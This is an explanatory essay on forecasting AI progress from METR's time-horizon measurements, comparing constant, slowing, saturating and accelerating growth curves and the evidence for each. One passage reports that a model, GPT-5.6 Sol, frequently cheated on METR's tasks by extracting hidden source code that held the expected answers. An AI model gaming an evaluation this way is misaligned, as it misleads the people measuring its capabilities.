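# Constant or slowing growth in AI capability: what the shape of the curve does to forecasts and to risk

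## How AI progress came to be measured in doublings, and the curves in dispute

People who forecast AI progress usually measure how capable past systems were, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. By this measure, AI capability has been doubling every few months. Many forecasters assume it will keep doubling at the same rate. Others expect each doubling to take longer than the last, the growth to stop at some maximum, or the doublings to come faster.

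Two forecasters can therefore agree on what AI does today and how fast it has grown, yet differ by years on when a danger will arrive, and also disagree on how long it will last. Suppose a harm becomes possible after seven more doublings, and both forecasters expect the next doubling to take four months. The first expects every doubling to take four months, so the harm becomes possible in 28 months. The second expects each doubling to take 20% longer than the one before, so it becomes possible in about 52 months. If the defence against that harm needs an eighth doubling, the first forecaster expects people to be without a defence for four months, and the second for about fourteen.

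Published forecasts divide in much the same way. *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts that the horizon has lately been growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing spending. People who expect acceleration can cite a METR finding that Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR found that by October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of its own AI.

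### From test scores to human hours

Before 2025, people mostly tracked AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why these gave no long trend line. AI systems came close to full marks soon after each test appeared, researchers replaced it with a harder one, and nobody could compare the new scores with the old. No single test had questions easy enough to measure the ability of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by early 2025 could write complex programs in a single attempt.

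METR combined three sets of problems, some existing and some new, and ranked every task by how long it takes a human expert. A task that takes an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, whichever set it came from. The shortest were 66 single-step tasks that take one to 30 seconds each, and the longest were machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

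The resulting chart soon reached investors and politicians. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip keeps doubling at a regular interval. Both trends show regular doubling, but components on a chip can be counted, whereas a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is a statistical estimate that other statisticians can criticise and improve.

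### How METR measures a time horizon

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

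METR first measures how long each task takes humans. It hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the task as fast as they can, and typically collects about four attempts per task. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The contractors know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

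Then the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on each task with a limit on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The result doesn't depend on how long the AI takes, and an AI with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes.

The last step turns successes and failures into one number. For each AI system METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p on a task of human time t:

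log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. The number α is higher for a more capable system, and β sets how steeply the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length t at which log₂(t) = α/β. At p = 80% the odds are four to one, and the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

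On the original set of tasks, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.57, so the odds of success fall by a little over 40% each time task length doubles. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. According to METR, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, so a single horizon does not apply to all intellectual work.

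### The series so far

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a correction METR made to its calculations in March 2026. The sixth comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| AI system | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
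| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's estimate is higher here than in the example above because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised the estimate by 55%. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to determine an upper bound.

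Later systems have run into the same limit. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that system an 80% horizon of four hours. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

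METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

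### Doubling time and doubling rate

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 91-fold in 32 months, from 3.5 minutes to 320. That is 6.5 doublings, or one about every five months. METR fits a line to all the leading systems rather than just these two, and its doubling time depends on the starting year: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The corresponding doubling rates, in doublings per year, are 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1. At the lowest rate the horizon grows a little under fourfold in a year, and at the highest it grows about 17-fold.

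*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, contains a typical forecast of this kind. Early in the year, its author started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author raised the central guess to 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace was real, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If that estimate is taken at face value, which the author does not do, more than half of the doublings expected for the whole year had happened by February.

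Counting in doublings makes large gaps look small. Naam argues that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, but notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, or about two and a half years of growth at 131 days each. For the same reason, some measurement errors don't affect the doubling time. If METR had recorded every human time as twice its true length, all the horizons would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

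But doublings need not all be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Some forecasters prefer the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score that isn't tied to human hours. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

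### Four curves

On a logarithmic chart, every doubling takes up the same height, so the slope of the line is the doubling rate. The curves in dispute differ in whether and how that slope changes. In the formulas below, H is the time horizon after t years, H₀ is the horizon today, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Appearance on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | H = H₀ · 2^(rt) | A straight line with a slope of r doublings a year |
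| Slowing growth | H = H₀ · (1 + t/a)^k | A line that bends towards the horizontal but keeps rising past every level |
| Saturating growth | H = L / (1 + e^(−s(t − m))) | Almost straight at first, then flattening out just below the level L |
| Accelerating growth | H = H₀ · (1 − t/a)^(−k) | A line that bends upwards and approaches the vertical as t approaches a |

The formula for slowing growth is the simplest of many. It makes each doubling take 2^(1/k) times as long as the one before, so k = 3.8 gives the 20% lengthening that the second forecaster expected in the example at the start. Growth is "slowing" in the sense that each doubling takes longer, but the number of hours gained each month can still increase. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, that forecaster expects the horizon to grow by about three hours a month during the first doubling and by over 60 hours a month during the seventh.

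In the formula for accelerating growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period a. No real quantity can follow such a curve to its end, so it can describe only the years before some limit takes hold. In gentler versions, such as H = H₀ · 2^(rt + ct²) with c greater than zero, the growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite.

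Saturating growth is the hardest to recognise early. In the logistic formula the doubling rate shrinks in proportion to H/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. When the horizon is at 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate, and the chart is almost indistinguishable from a straight line. At the inflection point, where t = m and the curve on an ordinary chart stops steepening, the horizon stands at half the ceiling and less than one full doubling remains. (If the S-shape is in the logarithm of the horizon instead, half of all the doublings are still to come at that point.)

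METR does not fit a logistic trend to its time horizons, partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. It also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. For models released up to March 2025, it compared a constant-rate exponential with a linear trend and with a hyperbola, whose growth rate rises over time. The exponential fitted much better than either.

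### Two meanings of "ceiling"

A ceiling on the level of capability is a maximum that the curve approaches but never passes, like L in the logistic formula. On a logarithmic chart, it is a horizontal line. A ceiling on the doubling rate is a maximum number of doublings per year, which appears on the same chart as a maximum slope. Capability can still grow without bound under a ceiling on the rate, and accelerating growth that reaches this ceiling continues as exponential growth at that maximum rate.

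Whether a ceiling applies to the level of capability or to its growth rate determines whether some events happen at all. If the time horizon is 12 hours today, a danger that begins at 768 hours is six doublings away. If the horizon can never exceed 500 hours, the danger never arrives, however fast the early growth. If instead the horizon can double at most four times a year, the danger is at least 18 months away, but the limit doesn't prevent it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slower growth rate, which doesn't rule out any level of capability. METR's 16-hour mark is a limit on what the present tasks can measure, not on capability or its growth rate.

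The level in such an example is a threshold, meaning a capability level at which something new becomes possible, such as a particular harm or defence. The window of vulnerability runs from the date AI makes a harm feasible to the date adequate protection against it is in place. That second date may depend on AI reaching a further threshold, on how long people take to build and install the protection, or on both.

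## The case that the doubling time stays constant

The case for a constant doubling time rests mainly on METR's first set of measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading AI systems released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, the newest, had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic chart, the horizons lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.96 or more depending on the data and method. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

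The method does not force the points onto a line, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian note. They criticise the estimates but do not dispute the exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also partly tested the trend on data they had not used to find it. They began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, which covered too short a period to give a reliable slope. They then wrote the 66 tasks of a few seconds each, which even GPT-2 could attempt, to extend the series to earlier models. The doubling time was 172 days for models released since 2023 on the longer tasks and 207 days for the full series, a difference within the margin of error.

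The pace also held up when Kwa and colleagues changed what they measured. At 80% success, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days. On tasks with more of the complications of real work, such as a changing environment or unstated scoring rules, the models did worse but improved at a similar pace. Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, but the doubling time was only about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates of how long humans take on the easiest of those problems were too low, which would exaggerate the growth. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls the trend line strikingly clear and takes this as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

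Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential partly because the alternatives they tried fitted poorly, and partly to avoid overfitting. A double exponential, whose growth rate itself rises exponentially, can match any data that an ordinary exponential matches, because it includes the ordinary one as a special case. But they had only 12 models, and a two-parameter line already fitted so well that they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. This reasoning supports using the simplest adequate curve, but leaves open whether the growth rate will change. They expected the trend to speed up as models were trained to act over many steps and, later, as AI research was automated, and they expected limits on computing to slow it somewhat.

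### How growth can stay exponential

Individual technologies usually follow S-curves, so a steady exponential needs an explanation. One is that new technologies keep replacing old ones. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers improved until they reached their limits, turbojets took over, and the record kept rising through three or four such generations.

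Suppose each new AI technique raises the time horizon tenfold over two years, then stops raising it just as the next technique becomes available. The horizon would rise in S-shaped steps, but over several steps it would average 1.7 doublings a year. AI may already have gone through one such transition. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observes that pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, seemed to be giving weaker returns than before. Developers had meanwhile greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

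For the average number of doublings a year to stay constant, though, new techniques must keep arriving at the same interval and multiplying capability by the same factor. If the next technique takes three years instead of two, the average falls to 1.1. New techniques can also stop arriving, as happened with the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

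The other explanation is that the inputs to AI grow exponentially. Suppose the time horizon H depends on the computing power C used in training as

H = c · Cᵏ

where c and k are constants. If C doubles every d months, H doubles every d/k months, and the growth is exactly exponential for as long as C keeps doubling on schedule. Kwa and colleagues put the growth in training computing since GPT-2 at 10,000-fold or more, which is at least 13.3 doublings. Over the same years the horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. Taken at face value, these figures make k about 0.9, so each doubling of computing came with slightly less than one doubling of the horizon. But better algorithms and more researchers arrived in the same years, and k includes their effect as well. On this account, the doubling time stays constant only while the inputs keep growing at their past rate.

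### Alexander's argument

Alexander wrote his essay against people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that any growth must stop at some physical or practical limit, as an epidemic does once almost everyone has caught the disease. But that doesn't show when AI will reach its limit, and the objection is reassuring only if growth stops before AI reaches the level people are worried about.

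He then argues that people who try to predict when a trend will level off tend to pick a date that is too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level out, but they kept falling. Official forecasters of solar power expected year after year that new installations would stop growing, but installations kept growing at the same pace. His third example is a team at Wharton that fitted flattening curves to METR's data in early 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded the prediction.

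Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, and he does not count how often trends have ended earlier than forecasters predicted. In his own airspeed example, anyone who extrapolated from the ramjet era would have been wrong. The cases show that it is hard to tell from a trend's shape when it will end, but they are weaker evidence that trends usually last longer than people expect.

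Alexander says the best way to predict when a process will end is to understand how it works. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can forecast when an epidemic will peak. AI forecasters understand some of their subject, such as the cost of data centres, but they do not know why larger models keep getting better or whether that could suddenly stop. For anyone who distrusts the detailed forecasting models, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

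He illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive in the last tiny fraction of the cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. He dates the current era of AI to 2019 and concludes that progress should continue for about another seven years. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he puts the chance that it lasts less than two more years at 22%.

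He does not show the calculation, but it is short. Let a be the age of the trend today and L its total length. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction a/L is equally likely to take any value between zero and one. The total length exceeds some number x whenever a/L is smaller than a/x, and the probability of that is a/x itself:

P(L > x) = a / x, for any x of at least a

This is a Pareto distribution. With a = 7, the probability that the trend lasts at least two more years (L > 9) is 7/9, or 78%. The probability that it ends sooner is 2/9, which is Alexander's 22%. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is s/(a + s).

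The "seven more years" is the median of this distribution. Alexander also calls it the average, but the average is infinite because very long lifetimes remain too likely. A steeper Pareto distribution, with P(L > x) = (a/x)², has an average of seven more years and gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

### Which trend, and since when?

The same formula also gives very different answers depending on what counts as the trend and when it began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start because he dates GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, to that year, though OpenAI released it in 2018. Kwa and colleagues cite research that found that the computing used to train AI began growing faster around 2010. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

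| Trend | Start | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in training computing | 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| AI progress since GPT-1, by Alexander's date | 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The current pace on Epoch AI's index | April 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

If the trend is simply that AI keeps improving quickly, it is reasonable to count from 2017 or 2019. But a constant doubling time is a narrower claim about the rate of improvement. Alexander's own rule, in his geyser passage, is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. For the rate, that suggests starting in 2024, which gives roughly even odds that the current pace lasts until May 2028. The trend could also end because growth speeds up, which would bring a dangerous capability sooner.

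The formula also assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's duration, which is doubtful. People began measuring and debating the growth of AI because it had become dramatic, which may tend to happen at a particular stage of a trend. The formula also makes a very strong prediction from almost no information, since seven more years at one doubling every 207 days would multiply the time horizon about 5,000-fold.

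Forecasters know roughly what chips, power and researchers cost, and can estimate how long spending on them can keep growing. Alexander agrees that forecasters should use such knowledge first, and offers the rule only as a default. The rule works as a reply to someone who says AI will soon level off but has no model of why. It adds little to the case for a constant rate once forecasters have a credible estimate of what drives the growth.

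### The doubling time has already changed

The main problem with this view is that the doubling time has not been constant so far. The table lists the published estimates, in days, by the release date of the earliest models included.

| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 207 | 172 | 143 (2024 models only) |
| METR, old tasks, models to November 2025 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
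| METR, new tasks, January 2026 | 196 | 131 | 89 |
| Poleg, data to April 2026 | 188 | 129 | not given |

The two middle rows come from METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026), and the last comes from a chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains from METR's results file. His estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 129 days or a little over four months, is the most recent in the table.

In every row with more than one estimate, the estimates that start later show faster doubling. The figures since 2019 also include the recent fast years, which hides part of the contrast. Splitting the series at GPT-4 shows the contrast more clearly. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon grew from two seconds to 3.5 minutes, or one doubling every 222 days. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled every 151 days.

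The high R² does not rule out such a change. If a quantity doubles twice as often in the second half of a period as in the first, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the logarithmic chart still has an R² of about 0.97. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was further above their line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose, which made the trend steeper. METR concludes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It has also timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. If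 those estimates are too long, recent growth looks faster than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which suggests another distortion. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so several of their doublings may have required little real improvement. But the fast pace continued above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, though the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

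The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. According to Epoch AI, the leading score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The data go back to December 2021 but are highly uncertain before 2023. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's series became 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

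Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On every measure except WeirdML V2, a single straight line since 2023 predicted less accurately than curves that allowed for acceleration. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

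The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. But the trends in two independent measures of capability, the time horizon and the index, steepened in 2024, which makes a constant doubling time since 2019 hard to defend.

### Exponential in stretches

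A defender can reply that growth is exponential in stretches, with a constant doubling time between occasional breaks. Epoch AI's test gives this some support. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the three accelerating measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

Epoch AI finds that the index has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. In its data, the leading score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in that month to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is just under 15 points a year in both periods. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so the close match is partly luck. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which makes 14 points a year a doubling every 130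 days. METR's series since 2023 gives almost the same figure.

Enough straight segments can approximate any smooth curve. A forecaster who starts a new segment whenever the pace changes can never be wrong, so the claim of a constant rate is testable only if it includes a prediction of how long the present segment will last. Epoch AI acknowledges that looking for a single break is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous. In its test, several steadily accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The data are therefore compatible with either a constant rate since 2024 or a rate that is still rising.

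A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time also depends on the period used to measure it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay by a member of METR's time-horizon project, estimates when AI could complete a task that takes a human one month of work, or 167 hours. The date is the end of 2027 at the recent rate of one doubling every four months, and the end of 2029 at the long-run rate of one every seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds a few months to the first date and about a year to the second, because the same extra doublings take longer at the slower rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, likewise extrapolates one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and says the resulting dates hold only if the trend continues.

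A break in the trend has a small effect on a long forecast if it is a single jump in capability, but a large one if it permanently changes the growth rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, so a one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

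It can take a long time to tell whether the doubling time has changed. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, but noted that the data also fitted a one-time jump with o3 followed by growth closer to the old pace. It forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 188 days, which looked like a return to the slower trend. But from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, it doubled every 104 days. A doubling time of 170 days would have put the leading horizon at about seven and a half hours in February 2026, which is within METR's interval of five to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

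## Whether the data already show the curve bending

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School, argues that METR's measurements show growth levelling off. It fits an S-curve to the time horizons and puts the inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth had been slowing for more than eight months when the paper appeared.

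### An S-curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, in minutes, for the 15 models that METR counts as the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, steepness and midpoint by least squares. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a fitted S-curve would not bend until far in the future, but on Ge and colleagues' curve, every model since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, lies on the nearly straight middle section.

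Their second model divides capability into two parts:

H = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the ability of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning training, which is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The base curve has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and then reasoning drove it. METR's trend can continue only if something as powerful as reasoning comes next, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether that will happen.

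The single S-curve model begins to flatten in June 2025. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply each other. Suppose there are k of them, each rising to a ceiling of 1, with inflection points spaced α apart. Before the first inflection point their product grows exponentially, and after the last it stays between a quarter and 1. In between, at time x, it is roughly

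f(x) ≈ exp( −(α/2) · (k − x/α)² )

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls by one each time another component passes its inflection point. With three technologies, growth starts at three times the rate of a single technology, then slows to twice that rate, then to the same rate, and finally to zero.

The plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also describes recent history poorly. On a logarithmic chart an S-curve bends downwards along its whole length, so a product of S-curves can only slow down, but METR's series and Epoch AI's index both sped up in 2024. The fitted two-part model can fit this acceleration because its reasoning term starts at zero and switches on with o1-preview, a feature the theorem leaves out.

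Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But their conclusion describes growth as plateauing or possibly linear. A later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a firmer claim that needs much stronger evidence than the claim that forecasts are fragile. That version's abstract repeats the more modest aim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

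### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by the mean squared error of each. The square root of that number is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 54 minutes |

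They warn that this comparison is unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways. The single S-curve has an advantage because it was fitted to minimise the same quantity used to score it, while METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

Squared error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. On the same tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 162 minutes, 30 times GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, so a curve that misses both by 10% incurs a penalty 900 times as large for the newer model. If a curve gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds, that 60-fold error would add no more to the total penalty than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by two minutes. If a curve misses every model by the same percentage, the four released between April and November 2025 account for close to nine-tenths of the total penalty, so the fit to "15 models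 since 2019" is mostly a fit to those four.

The single S-curve's ceiling, which the paper does not give, can be estimated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. On METR's old task set, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about three and a half hours.

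A logistic curve with that ceiling and midpoint matches the 2025 models well if it starts out doubling about every three months. Extended back to earlier models, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute, a tenth of the measured value, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. These errors are small in minutes, but they amount to about three and a half doublings for GPT-4 and 12 for GPT-2. Measured in doublings, METR's straight line fits far better.

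Logarithms are the more natural choice because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, about a factor of two either way, and its interval for GPT-4 on the same tasks is proportionally about as wide. The S-curve's typical error of five minutes is much smaller than the uncertainty in the newest measurements, so the curve may be fitting noise.

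The Wharton approach has some merit, though, because whether growth is slowing now depends on the newest models, and a curve could describe them correctly while being wrong about GPT-2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of seven years of data could also hide a recent bend. But the newest models provide only a handful of points with wide intervals, and those points show no bend on a logarithmic scale. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon on the old tasks doubled about every 175 days, slightly faster than the trend since 2019. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result on-trend.

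### The models that came next

The next models passed the estimated ceiling of three and a half hours. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the Wharton paper appeared. Its horizon on the old tasks was 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, but the interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone did not rule out the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, is above the ceiling. Alexander cites this miss in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

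METR's original trend, like the S-curve, gave a forecast that was too low. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025 gives just over three hours a year later. Because the S-curve levels off, its forecast could not catch up.

The two-part model allows more growth. It matches METR's old exponential until July 2026, when that trend was at about six hours. By then the reasoning curve had just passed its midpoint, so its remaining growth could at most double the total. That suggests a ceiling of around 12 hours, or somewhat more if the base model was still improving. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is higher, at least 16 hours, but its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours does not rule out this ceiling.

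The November 2026 results would rule it out, if second-hand accounts of them are accurate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than three times the estimated ceiling of the two-part model and about 12 times that of the single S-curve.

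These results refute particular ceilings, but they do not show that growth has no ceiling, because anyone can refit the S-curve with a higher ceiling after each new model. Ge and colleagues' weaker claim, that several curves can fit the same history and then diverge, still holds even though their own curve failed.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

In the same month, Moss (2026) published a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that supports this weaker claim with better methods. Moss used item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but Moss lets each task have its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes a human and partly on chance.

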